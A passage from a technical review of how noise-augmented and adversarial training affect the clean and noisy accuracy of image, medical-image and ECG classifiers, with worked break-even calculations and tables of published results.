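With Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network loses 1.7 points of accuracy on clean photographs (c) and gains 27.2 on noisy ones (g), so it is more accurate overall once about 6% of photographs are noisy. On foggy photographs it is 6 points less accurate than the standard network, so it does worse on any mix of clean and foggy photographs. This is probably because a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint differences in brightness, which are most of what remains visible in fog.

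A small change to the noise a network was trained on can sharply reduce its accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested the noise-trained network on images with the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise to the images in memory, but only 10% when they used published copies of the same noisy images saved as compressed files, although people can barely see the difference. Wearables that filter or compress a signal before classifying it could have the same problem if the developer has not put the artificial noise through the same steps.

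### Noise that a model can recognise

The two-feature trade-off depends on using the same weights for every input. If a classifier could detect which inputs were noisy, it could use weights of 4 and 1 on clean inputs and 4 and 17 on noisy ones. It would then score 98.7% on clean inputs and 86.7% on noisy ones, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Inputs in use aren't labeled as clean or noisy, but their values contain clues. A clean reading of A lies within 1 of its class average about 95% of the time, so a reading of 5 almost certainly contains noise. Suppose half of all inputs have noise on A. The best possible classifier then adds 2B to a curved function of A and answers with the sign of the total. That function rises to about 2.1 near A = 1, falls to about 1.2 near A = 2.4, where noise is the more likely explanation, and then climbs again slowly.

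| Classifier | Clean input | Noise on A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 98.7% | 72.6% | 85.7% |
| Weights fitted to the noise | 89.0% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Best curved rule, noise unmarked | 96.3% | 84.5% | 90.4% |
| Switching weights, noise marked | 98.7% | 86.7% | 92.7% |

Compared with the standard weights, the curved rule loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy instead of 9.7, and its break-even share is about 17%. It has only two numbers to work with, so it cannot avoid the loss entirely. A recording with thousands of values should contain far more information about its own noise.

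The best evidence for this comes from denoisers, which are networks that remove noise from an image. According to *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025), researchers have worked for decades on cleaning images without knowing the noise level. In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of denoisers that differed only in whether the network received the noise level as an extra input. On photographs of faces and bedrooms, the network without this input removed noise as well as the one with it, so it must have worked out the level from the image. The level matters, because when they gave the informed network too low a value, its output stayed noisy, and when they gave it too high a value, its output was blurred.

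They also prove how precise such an estimate can be. Let d be the number of values in the input and k, roughly, the number of independent ways in which clean inputs vary. Leaving out constants, the squared relative error of the estimate is at most

1/d + k²/d²

For a recording with 5,000 values, the relative error is about 2% when k = 50 and about 20% when k = 1,000. In simulations with k = 2, the estimates scattered widely when the data had two dimensions and clustered tightly when the data had many more.

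In *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, Shen (2026) proves that no method can do much better across this class of signals, because variation in the signal can look like noise. The simplest estimator subtracts the average power of clean inputs from the power of the observed input. If signal and noise both have variance 1 in each of 5,000 independent values, this estimate of the noise variance is typically off by only 0.04. But for ECGs, if the power of clean recordings differed by 30% from patient to patient, the estimate would be off by about 0.3 however long the recording. A better estimator has to use the form of the signal as well as its power. Shen mentions older methods that measure the noise in patches of an image with little texture, and the nearly flat stretches between heartbeats could serve the same purpose in an ECG.

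Both analyses assume Gaussian noise of equal strength in every value, and Shen also assumes that the distribution of clean signals is known. Muscle noise fits the first assumption fairly well, but a movement artifact with the shape and timing of a heartbeat does not, and it would be much harder for a model to recognise.

If the theory is right, a flexible network trained on both clean and noisy copies of the data should lose little clean accuracy when the noise is easy to recognise. It should lose more if the noise resembles the signal, if the network is too simple to switch between rules, or if every training copy is noisy. The noise-adapted ECG detector described at the start fits this prediction, since it lost no measurable clean accuracy, but it is only one case. Learning two rules also probably takes more data than learning one.

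### Why a little noise can raise clean accuracy

Noise in training can also improve a model on clean inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explains this by expanding the network's output around each clean input. The part of the error that is proportional to the noise cancels, because the noise is as often positive as negative. The next part contains the squared slope of the output and a term for its curvature, and the curvature term vanishes near the best solution. What remains, for noise of variance η² and squared error, is

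error with noise ≈ error without noise + (η²/2)·(average squared slope of the output)

Training on noisy copies has nearly the same effect as a penalty on steep slopes. It favours a smooth function over one that bends sharply to fit individual training examples. For cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, Bishop derives a similar penalty that divides the squared slope by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. The penalty for a given slope is about 25 times larger at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5, so it is largest for outputs that change fast where the network is confident.

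In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, which statisticians call ridge regression. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) gives a related result for a simple type of network with fixed random features. As the number of noisy copies grows, training on them becomes equivalent to training with a weighted ridge penalty.

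Whether the penalty helps depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model learns a slope whose true value is 1 from inputs of +1 and −1 and outputs with random error of variance 4. With n examples, ordinary fitting gives an average squared error of 4/n in the slope. Training on many copies with input noise of variance 1 halves the fitted slope, which introduces a systematic error of ½ but cuts the random part of the squared error from 4/n to 1/n.

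| Training examples | Squared error without noise | Squared error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The same noise halves the error when there are 4 examples and makes it 25 times larger when there are 400. A classifier with many features benefits in a similar way, because the penalty limits weights that a small sample has inflated by chance. Training with noise should therefore improve clean accuracy mainly in small studies with mild noise, which may include medical datasets with few confirmed cases. However, Bishop's derivation holds only for small noise, and noise as strong as the heartbeat is far outside that range.

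### Very strong training noise leaves only class averages

A separate theory covers noise at the other extreme. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. They gave each training pixel a probability p of being replaced by a random value, kept the labels correct and tested on clean pictures. At p = 0.75 people can hardly recognise the training pictures, yet the networks classified 80–90% of clean digits correctly and 70–80% of the clothes and characters.

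They explain this with a calculation for very wide networks. When p is close to 1, a single training picture contains almost no information, and what survives is the average over all pictures of a class. To a first approximation, the network gives each class the score

average over pixels of [pixel value × (class average of that pixel − overall average)]

and chooses the class with the highest score. This is a centroid classifier, which compares the input with one template per class. The result does not depend on the number of layers or the exact distribution of the noise. In their experiments, real networks followed the rule closely above about p = 0.9 and began to depart from it below that.

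The two-feature example has the same limit. Its class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the centroid rule weights A and B equally. As equal noise on both features grows, the weights fitted to it also approach equality, because the original variances of 0.25 and 1 matter less and less. Equal weights score 96.3% on clean inputs and 80.9% with noise of variance 4 on either feature. They are a reasonable choice for a developer who does not know which feature the noise will affect, since their worst score is higher than that of the standard weights (72.6%) or the weights fitted to noise on A (70.9%). However, they lower clean accuracy by 2.4 points because they ignore how reliable each feature is.

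Between the extremes, the best training noise depends on the noise in use. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks on digits at 21 levels of corruption and tested each network at 81 levels. The best training level for each test level was close to that level, so a network for clean pictures should train on nearly clean pictures. Every network, even those trained on heavy noise, did best on clean test pictures. When the test level is unknown, they recommend training at a corruption level of about p = 0.65, which gave the best average over all test levels from 0 to 1. That average counts nearly unreadable pictures as heavily as clean ones, so the best training level will be much lower if most recordings on a ward are clean.

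The centroid result may also transfer poorly to ECGs. Digits sit in the middle of the picture, so their class averages still look like digits. Heartbeats occur at different times in different patients' ten-second recordings, so averaging the raw recordings would flatten the beats almost completely. Very strong training noise would probably do less harm if the developer first aligned the beats or used a network designed to handle shifts in time.

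### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Accuracy under random noise also reveals something about worst-case changes. Suppose a classifier's boundary is flat near some input, and Gaussian noise with spread σ in each value causes errors with probability μ. Ford and colleagues point out that the distance from the input to the nearest error is then

distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance from the input to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise typically moves the input much further, by about σ√n for an input of n values. For a recording of 5,000 samples, that is 7.1, or 30 times the distance to the nearest error.

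These figures are compatible because only the part of the noise that points at the boundary can cause an error, while the rest moves the recording parallel to it. The part that points at the boundary has a spread of 0.1 however many samples the recording has. An attacker directs the whole change toward the boundary. A detector can therefore be right 99% of the time under realistic noise and still fail under a deliberate change too small to see. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for randomized smoothing gives the same 0.23 when the top answer has a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%.

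Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. For most test images, the nearest error an attack could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. A theorem about Gaussian noise supports the link for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean input. If at least 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1 are errors, half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

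Training against attacks should therefore usually help with random noise, and training on noise should usually help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found both effects on CIFAR-10, although noise training increased the tolerance to noise more and adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. One classifier of handwritten digits was an exception. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small attacks, but it scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for a standard model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Earlier work had found that such a model can resist small attacks simply by rounding pixels to black or white.

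Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, suggest why removing nearby errors need not reduce clean accuracy. On an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to changes that produce realistic pictures removed 90% of them, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the errors that noise training removed were therefore far from any difficult case, in regions where moving the boundary does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

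The flat-boundary formula assumes that the noise spreads evenly over 5,000 directions, one for each sample in the recording. But much of the noise from a moving electrode is slow drift, which lies in only a few directions. Suppose the noise still typically moves the input by 7.1, but always along the line to the nearest error, 0.23 away. It would then cross the boundary 49% of the time instead of 1%. If it always moved the input parallel to the boundary, it would never cross. Two recordings with the same signal-to-noise ratio can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a model trained on evenly spread noise may have learned little about drift.

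## Training experiments on images

The theory of random noise predicts that a flexible network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy inputs will lose little clean accuracy, provided the noise is easy to recognise. Images are convenient for testing this because researchers can disturb a photograph however they like and still know its true class. Image experiments have also produced the best measurements of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

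### Adding a share of noisy images

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of noisy images in the training set. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 and corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to the lowest or highest possible value. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine detail.

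The study used three strengths of each disturbance. For each strength, it trained networks with nine proportions of disturbed images, from none to all, and repeated each experiment ten times. It then tested the networks on clean images and on a "fully polluted" test set, in which every image had the same disturbance as the noisy training images.

Salt-and-pepper noise gave the clearest result. At the highest strength, which replaces a fifth of the pixels, a network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of noisy images correctly. Making 10–20% of the training images noisy raised this to about 91% and lowered accuracy on clean images from roughly 93% to 91%. The loss in clean accuracy, c, is therefore about 2 points and the gain on noisy images, g, about 66, so the noise-trained network is more accurate overall once about 3% of images are noisy.

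For all three disturbances at full strength, most of the improvement came from making just 5% of the training images noisy (2,250 of 45,000). Raising the share beyond about 10% made little difference. A developer who expects this kind of noise therefore has little reason to disturb the whole training set.

This fits the theory fairly well. Scattered black and white pixels are rare in clean photographs, so a network can easily detect them, and the remaining pixels are intact. Blur is harder to recognise, because a sharp picture of a smooth object looks much like a blurred picture of a detailed one, and it also destroys information. With the strongest blur, training raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to just over 80%, well below the 91% for salt-and-pepper noise.

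Blur also reduced clean accuracy more. Networks trained with the mildest blur stayed at about 92% on clean images, but with the two stronger blurs, clean accuracy dropped as the share of blurred training images grew. A network trained only on blurred images cannot learn from fine detail. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues put the drop at "around 20%", which could mean a fall of 20 points or a fall to 20%. This figure probably applies to the largest shares of blurred images, because they also conclude that 10% of noisy images in training has little effect on clean accuracy.

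They suggest that very strong Gaussian noise constrains the network too much, because networks trained with it scored lower on noisy images than networks trained with milder noise. But each network was tested on noise of the same strength it was trained with, so the networks trained on the strongest noise had the hardest test. This alone could explain their lower scores.

The experiment is also a best case, because the training noise matches the test noise. It shows how little clean accuracy a network can lose in learning to handle noise that the developer has predicted exactly.

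### Noise of another kind or strength

Earlier experiments had shown how much depends on that prediction. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks outperformed people on the distortions used in training but did very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within a fixed range.

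Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that such failures depend on the spatial frequency of the disturbance. Noise that changes from one pixel to the next has a high frequency, while fog, which changes brightness gradually across a picture, has a low one. Training with Gaussian noise, or with attacks, helped against high-frequency disturbances but made networks worse on fog and changed contrast. The noise-trained ImageNet network of Ford and colleagues, which lost 6 points on foggy photographs, fits this pattern.

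Patch Gaussian (2019) was an early attempt to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. It adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed patch of each training image and leaves the rest clean. According to Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, the method made networks more robust to common corruptions without lowering clean accuracy, and sometimes raised it. This is probably because every image still contains fine detail that the network can learn from.

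Later work has tried to imitate more closely the disturbance expected in use. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign, using each clean training image and a snowy or rainy version of it. They made the altered versions with a second network that had learned how bad weather changes pictures of signs.

They chose the simulated weather in three ways. The simplest was to draw it at random. The second was to draw ten versions and keep the one on which the classifier did worst. The third, which took the most computation, was a ten-step search for the weather that raised the classifier's error most. This search resembles adversarial training, except that it covers kinds of snow or rain instead of arbitrary changes to pixels.

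The test images came in five levels of severity. In the heaviest snow, the classifier trained only on clean signs classified less than 70% of the images correctly. All three versions trained on heavy simulated snow scored about 76%, so the search, which takes more computation, had no advantage over a random draw. Rain was more difficult, as the following results for the heaviest rain show.

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
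|---|---|
| Clean signs only | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | 54.0% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of general image edits) | 29.7% |
| Random simulated rain, severity 5 | 59.2% |
| Random simulated rain, severity 2 | 66.1% |
| Worst simulated rain, severity 5 | 62.8% |
| Worst simulated rain, severity 2 | 70.2% |

AugMix and adversarial training on pixel changes both did worse than no special training. The comparison is not quite fair to AugMix, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues replaced its original loss function with a simpler one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose method will protect against a particular disturbance.

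The strength of the simulated weather also mattered. Training at severity 5 gave 2 to 3 points higher accuracy on the heaviest snow than training at severity 2. Training at severity 2 was slightly better in light snow, mainly because the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. For the search method, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.6 points after training at severity 2 and 4.1 points after training at severity 5. These results agree with the finding of Tahmassebpur and colleagues that the best training noise is close to the noise in the test.

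Rain was an exception to the pattern. Classifiers trained on moderate rain did about 7 points better in the heaviest rain than classifiers trained on heavy rain, with both the random draw and the search. Heavy simulated rain may hide so much of the sign that the classifier learns little from it, or the simulated rain at severity 5 may not resemble the test images closely enough. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a developer cannot assume that training on the worst conditions expected gives the best results in them.

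The study used one dataset of small images and one simple network, so its exact figures may not apply to a modern driving system. For wearables, the closest equivalent would be a generator that learns motion artifacts from real recordings, but such recordings are often scarce before a device is on the market.

### Adversarial training and ordinary corruptions

Developers can use adversarial training without predicting the kind of noise a classifier will meet. This would be a considerable advantage if the resulting robustness carried over to ordinary disturbances, but the rain result suggests that it may not. Earlier evidence indicates that whether it carries over depends partly on the type of network.

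*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 published network designs and more than 1,200 automatically generated ones on ImageNet. It tested them against attacks, natural disturbances such as those in ImageNet-C, and "system noise", which arises when two pieces of software decode or resize the same photograph slightly differently.

Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks, natural disturbances and system noise in transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and in MLP-Mixers, a simpler design that also works on patches. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did not benefit as consistently. But among models of similar size trained the same way, convolutional networks were the most robust to natural disturbances and system noise, and transformers were the most robust to attacks. The traffic-sign classifier was convolutional.

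In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on five collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images for research. The collections contain microscope images of tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), scans of the retina (OctMNIST), slices from CT scans (OrganSMNIST) and ultrasound images (BreastMNIST). The researchers reduced all images to 32 × 32 pixels.

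They first tested whether these images contain useful nonrobust features, which are predictive patterns that tiny changes can reverse. To isolate these features, they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, choosing target classes at random and changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255. The visible anatomy was unrelated to the new labels, yet a network trained only on the altered images reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on untouched images from PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class, so a common class can't dominate the result.

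Mouton and colleagues used TRADES, which has separate terms for clean error and for stability under attack, to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. They again allowed changes of up to 4 brightness steps. They tuned the training settings of every network, including the standard ones, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

Finally, they tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with ordinary corruptions, including Gaussian noise, blur, altered contrast and compression. The table shows the two collections with the largest reported changes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

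| Collection | Network | Clean | Corrupted | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | |
| PathMNIST | Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 37% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | |
| OctMNIST | Robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 24% |

On OctMNIST, the robust network scores 10.3 points lower than the standard one on clean images and 33.2 points higher on corrupted ones. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it scores 12.5 points lower on clean images and 20.9 points higher on corrupted ones. If 10% of a laboratory's tissue images were corrupted in these ways, the standard network would score about 82% overall and the robust one about 73%, so the standard network would be the better choice even though its accuracy collapses on corrupted images. This calculation gives every class equal weight, because the scores are balanced accuracies, and assumes that the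 laboratory's corruptions resemble the average of those in the test set.

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points and, in most of them, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the robust network was not the best on corrupted images and even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well. Patterns that a deliberate attack can reverse are therefore not always fragile under ordinary noise, as expected if random disturbances rarely point in the harmful direction.

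Resistance to attacks was also a poor guide to performance under ordinary corruption. Mouton and colleagues attacked their networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The standard networks classified almost no images correctly, while the robust ones scored between 57% and 74%. On PathMNIST, the robust network scored 57.5% under attack but only 45.8% on corrupted images. The attack can shift each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps, while blur or a change in contrast can shift it much further, so worst-case accuracy under the attack doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy under corruption.

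Mouton and colleagues did not train a network on the corruptions themselves, which would have been an important comparison, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10, noise-augmented training raised accuracy on noisy images by 66 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 2. Although the datasets differ, noise-augmented training would probably have given a better trade-off on the medical images too, at least for the corruptions it included. The high break-even shares in the table are best read as describing the trade-off when a developer uses adversarial training against ordinary noise. They do not establish the minimum clean accuracy that a developer must give up for robustness.

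Their corruptions are also artificial, and the images are much smaller than those doctors use. Results might differ on images from another hospital with a different scanner or method of staining tissue.

### Attacks of many sizes

Adversarial training requires a developer to choose how large an attack to prepare for. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured the effect of choosing the wrong size. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times, each time with a different maximum attack size, and tested every network at every size. Sizes are in brightness steps out of 255, and size 0 means clean images.

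| Training size | Clean | Attack size 1 | Attack size 2 | Attack size 4 | Attack size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

In almost every column, the network trained at the same attack size as the test does best, but training against larger attacks lowers accuracy on clean images more. Training at size 1 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 28.9 points, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of images carry such an attack. Moving from training size 1 to size 8 lowers clean accuracy by another 9 points and raises accuracy against the largest attacks, those of size 8, by 22.6 points. It also lowers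 accuracy against attacks of size 1. The network trained at size 8 is more accurate overall than the one trained at size 1 only if more than about 29% of images carry an attack of size 8.

Light adversarial training is often the better choice when attacks are rare or their size is unknown. Even when every attack has size 8, the lightly trained network becomes more accurate than the standard one once about 9% of inputs are attacked, compared with about 20% for the heavily trained network.

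Hou and Liu then built a single network for all attack sizes. It takes the attack size as an extra input, and a small added module uses it to rescale and shift the signals inside the network. The module adds less than 5% to the parameter count. During training, they varied the attack size at random and drew clean images more often than images attacked at any one size.

Given the correct size as input, this network scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at size 8. It lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11.0 for the network trained only at size 8. It corresponds to the switching classifier in the two-feature example.

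As in that example, much of the benefit depends on knowing which inputs are disturbed. If the network always receives size 8 as its extra input, it scores 87.4% on clean images. That is 3.4 points better than the network trained only at size 8, but about a third of the improvement from the correct input. If it always receives size 0, its accuracy against the largest attacks falls to 11.7%. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown attack size to future work.

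The results are also worse under attacks stronger than the 20-step one used for the figures above. Under AutoAttack at size 8, the single network scored 25.3%, while the network trained at that size scored 31.3%. With a larger network the gap was wider, at 24.5% against 37.5%. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their method matches or beats the specialised networks at every size and under every attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with more classes, the smaller version also scored 5.4 points lower on clean images than a standard network, even with the correct size as input.

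The idea may suit ordinary noise better than attacks. An attacker tries to hide the change, whereas muscle noise in an ECG is often visible. Denoising theory also suggests that a network can estimate the strength of this noise from the recording. Hou and Liu did not test random noise, so this remains a conjecture.

### Current scores and the remaining gap

Adversarial training has improved greatly since the experiments that first drew attention to the trade-off. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under any stronger attack known for a particular network. For CIFAR-10, attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The following table shows the most robust entry from selected years, as listed in April 2026. The loss of clean accuracy and the break-even share are relative to the standard network on the leaderboard, which scores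 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack.

| Year of entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean cost c | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 7.6 | 15% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 5.1 | 8% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 | 4% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 1.1 | 1.5% |

Clean accuracy and robustness rose together, so the networks of 2018 had not reached a fixed limit. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. The 2024 leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual dataset. Two other 2024 entries, which each combine a standard and a robust network, exceed 95% accuracy on clean images, with robust accuracies of 68% and 70%.

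The list also gives reason to be cautious about claims that a defence adds robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Three defences from 2020 kept their clean accuracy above 90% because they had gained almost no robustness, and under AutoAttack they classify less than 2% of images correctly.

However, the fall in c from 7.6 points to 1.1 overstates the progress, because the comparison always uses the same standard network, which is smaller than the recent leaders and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with better standard networks. The best standard network for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which is 5.8 points higher than that of the 2024 leader. With that gap, the break-even share is about 7% if the standard network misclassifies every image under attack.

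Bunzel also compared robust networks with standard networks of the same design, where published scores allowed an exact match. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include many old networks, so they are higher than the loss with the best current methods. But some of the robust networks trained on extra data that their standard counterparts lacked, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. The published scores also come from different training procedures. A fair comparison would train both versions of each network on the same data, and nobody has published such a comparison for most of the leading designs.

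Robust networks still lose more clean accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader scores 75.2% on clean images and 42.7% under attack, while the best standard network in Bunzel's comparison scores 96.1% on clean images. This 21-point gap in clean accuracy is more than three times the gap on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, and many of its classes resemble each other, so both the shortage of data and the overlap between classes could contribute.

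On ImageNet, the usual test allows changes of 4 brightness steps. The most robust RobustBench entry in Bunzel's comparison scores 78.8% on clean photographs and 62.1% under attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. This network, which is not in Bunzel's comparison, scored 83.9% on clean photographs and 71.0% under attack.

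To limit the computing power needed, the network was trained first on small versions of the images with a two-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a stronger, three-step attack. The largest network still took about 12 times as much computing power as the previous best. The largest network also coped well with kinds of attack not used in its training.

| ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
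|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Network by Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Median standard network | 82.6% | not reported |
| Best standard network | 91.0% | not reported |

On clean photographs, the robust network by Wang and colleagues is slightly more accurate than the median standard network in Bunzel's comparison but 7.1 points less accurate than the best. If the best standard network fails completely under attack, as standard networks do on CIFAR-10, the break-even share is about 9%. For the RobustBench leader, it is about 16%.

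More varied data helped even without longer training. When Wang and colleagues replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a collection of about 13 million and kept the number of training steps the same, clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% and accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. This agrees with the argument of Raghunathan and colleagues that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy, but it does not prove it, because standard networks also improve with more data and Wang and colleagues compare their networks only with other robust ones. Their results show that a robust network can be very accurate, but not how much more accurate a standard network of the same size would have been.

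Few medical developers could use the same approach. The handheld rhythm classifier was trained on 3 million hospital ECGs, a very large collection for medicine, but the leading CIFAR-10 classifier used a hundred times as many synthetic images to distinguish ten kinds of object. Noise-augmented training needs far less data, and in the image experiments it lost less clean accuracy for disturbances that a developer can record or simulate.

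## Training experiments on heart and sleep recordings

Researchers have repeated these training experiments on ECGs and EEGs, where labelled recordings are scarcer than labelled photographs but real electrode noise is available. In most of the experiments, robust training reduced clean accuracy only slightly, and in a few with small datasets it improved clean accuracy. Larger drops tended to occur with very strong training noise or a network that had little room to adapt.

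### Detecting a weak heart from one lead

Khunte and colleagues built their two detectors from 385,601 ECGs of 116,210 patients at Yale New Haven Hospital. Each patient had a heart ultrasound within 15 days of the ECG, and an ECG counted as positive if the left ventricle pumped out less than 40% of its blood per beat. The researchers kept only lead I and divided the data by patient, with 85% for training, 5% for choosing settings and 10% for testing.

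To train the robust model, they filtered random Gaussian noise into four frequency bands, each imitating a common disturbance.

| Frequency band | Disturbance it imitates |
|---|---|
| 3–12 Hz | Tremor |
| 12–50 Hz | Slower muscle activity |
| 50–100 Hz | Electrode movement, mains interference |
| 100–150 Hz | Faster muscle activity, mains interference |

The training data included each ECG twice. Whenever the program loaded an ECG, it randomly chose a band and an SNR of 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25. It is unclear from the published description whether one of the two copies stayed clean.

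The test noise came from real electrodes, and neither model was trained on it. Three half-hour recordings from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database contain electrode motion, muscle noise and baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole signal). The fourth source was a 30-second recording from a KardiaMobile 6L, a portable ECG device. To isolate its noise, the researchers split the recording into frequencies and kept only the weak ones. The table gives results at an SNR of 0.5, the noisiest setting.

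| Test noise | AUROC, standard | AUROC, robust | Specificity, standard | Specificity, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.896 | 69% | 68% |
| Portable device | 0.723 | 0.871 | 13% | 52% |
| Electrode motion | 0.792 | 0.858 | 8% | 40% |
| Muscle | 0.807 | 0.871 | 21% | 61% |
| Baseline wander | 0.802 | 0.883 | 16% | 63% |

The robust model performs better under every kind of noise, including baseline wander, which lies mostly below the lowest training band. On photographs, Yin and colleagues found that training on fast-changing noise made networks worse at handling slow changes such as fog. That did not happen here, perhaps because the training noise reached down to 3 Hz.

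The robust model may do slightly worse on clean ECGs by another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC averages a detector's precision over all levels of sensitivity, so it reflects how many of the people with the highest risk scores are ill. Guessing would score about 0.08, the share of ill people in the test set as calculated from the other scores. On clean ECGs, the standard model scored 0.475 and the robust one 0.455. With noise from the portable device, they scored 0.200 and 0.392. Khunte and colleagues give no margin of error for the AUPRC, so the difference of 0.02 on clean ECGs could be due to chance.

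In the break-even formula for specificity, the robust model loses 1.2 points on clean ECGs (c) and gains 39.1 points on ECGs with portable-device noise (g), so it correctly clears more healthy people overall once about 3% of recordings are that noisy. But sensitivity also changed on noisy recordings, because the researchers kept each model's threshold at the value that gave 90% sensitivity on clean ones. The following table converts the results into errors per 1,000 people, of whom 82 are ill.

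| | Missed patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ECGs, standard model | 7 | 286 |
| Clean ECGs, robust model | 6 | 297 |
| Noisy ECGs, standard model | 2 | 797 |
| Noisy ECGs, robust model | 4 | 438 |

On clean ECGs, the robust model raised 11 more false alarms than the standard model and missed one fewer patient. Slightly lowering the standard model's threshold would have the same effect, so the loss of specificity is weak evidence of a real trade-off. Noise raised the standard model's risk scores so much that it flagged 88% of people. It therefore missed very few patients, but it barely distinguished them from everyone else. The standard model would be the better choice on these recordings only if one missed patient counted as much as about 270 false alarms.

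A developer could recover part of the standard model's specificity by raising the threshold for noisy recordings, but the robust model's AUROC would still be 0.15 higher. The robust model's advantage shrinks with milder noise. With muscle noise at an SNR of 2, specificity is 63% for the standard model and 65% for the robust one, and the break-even share for specificity rises to about 34%.

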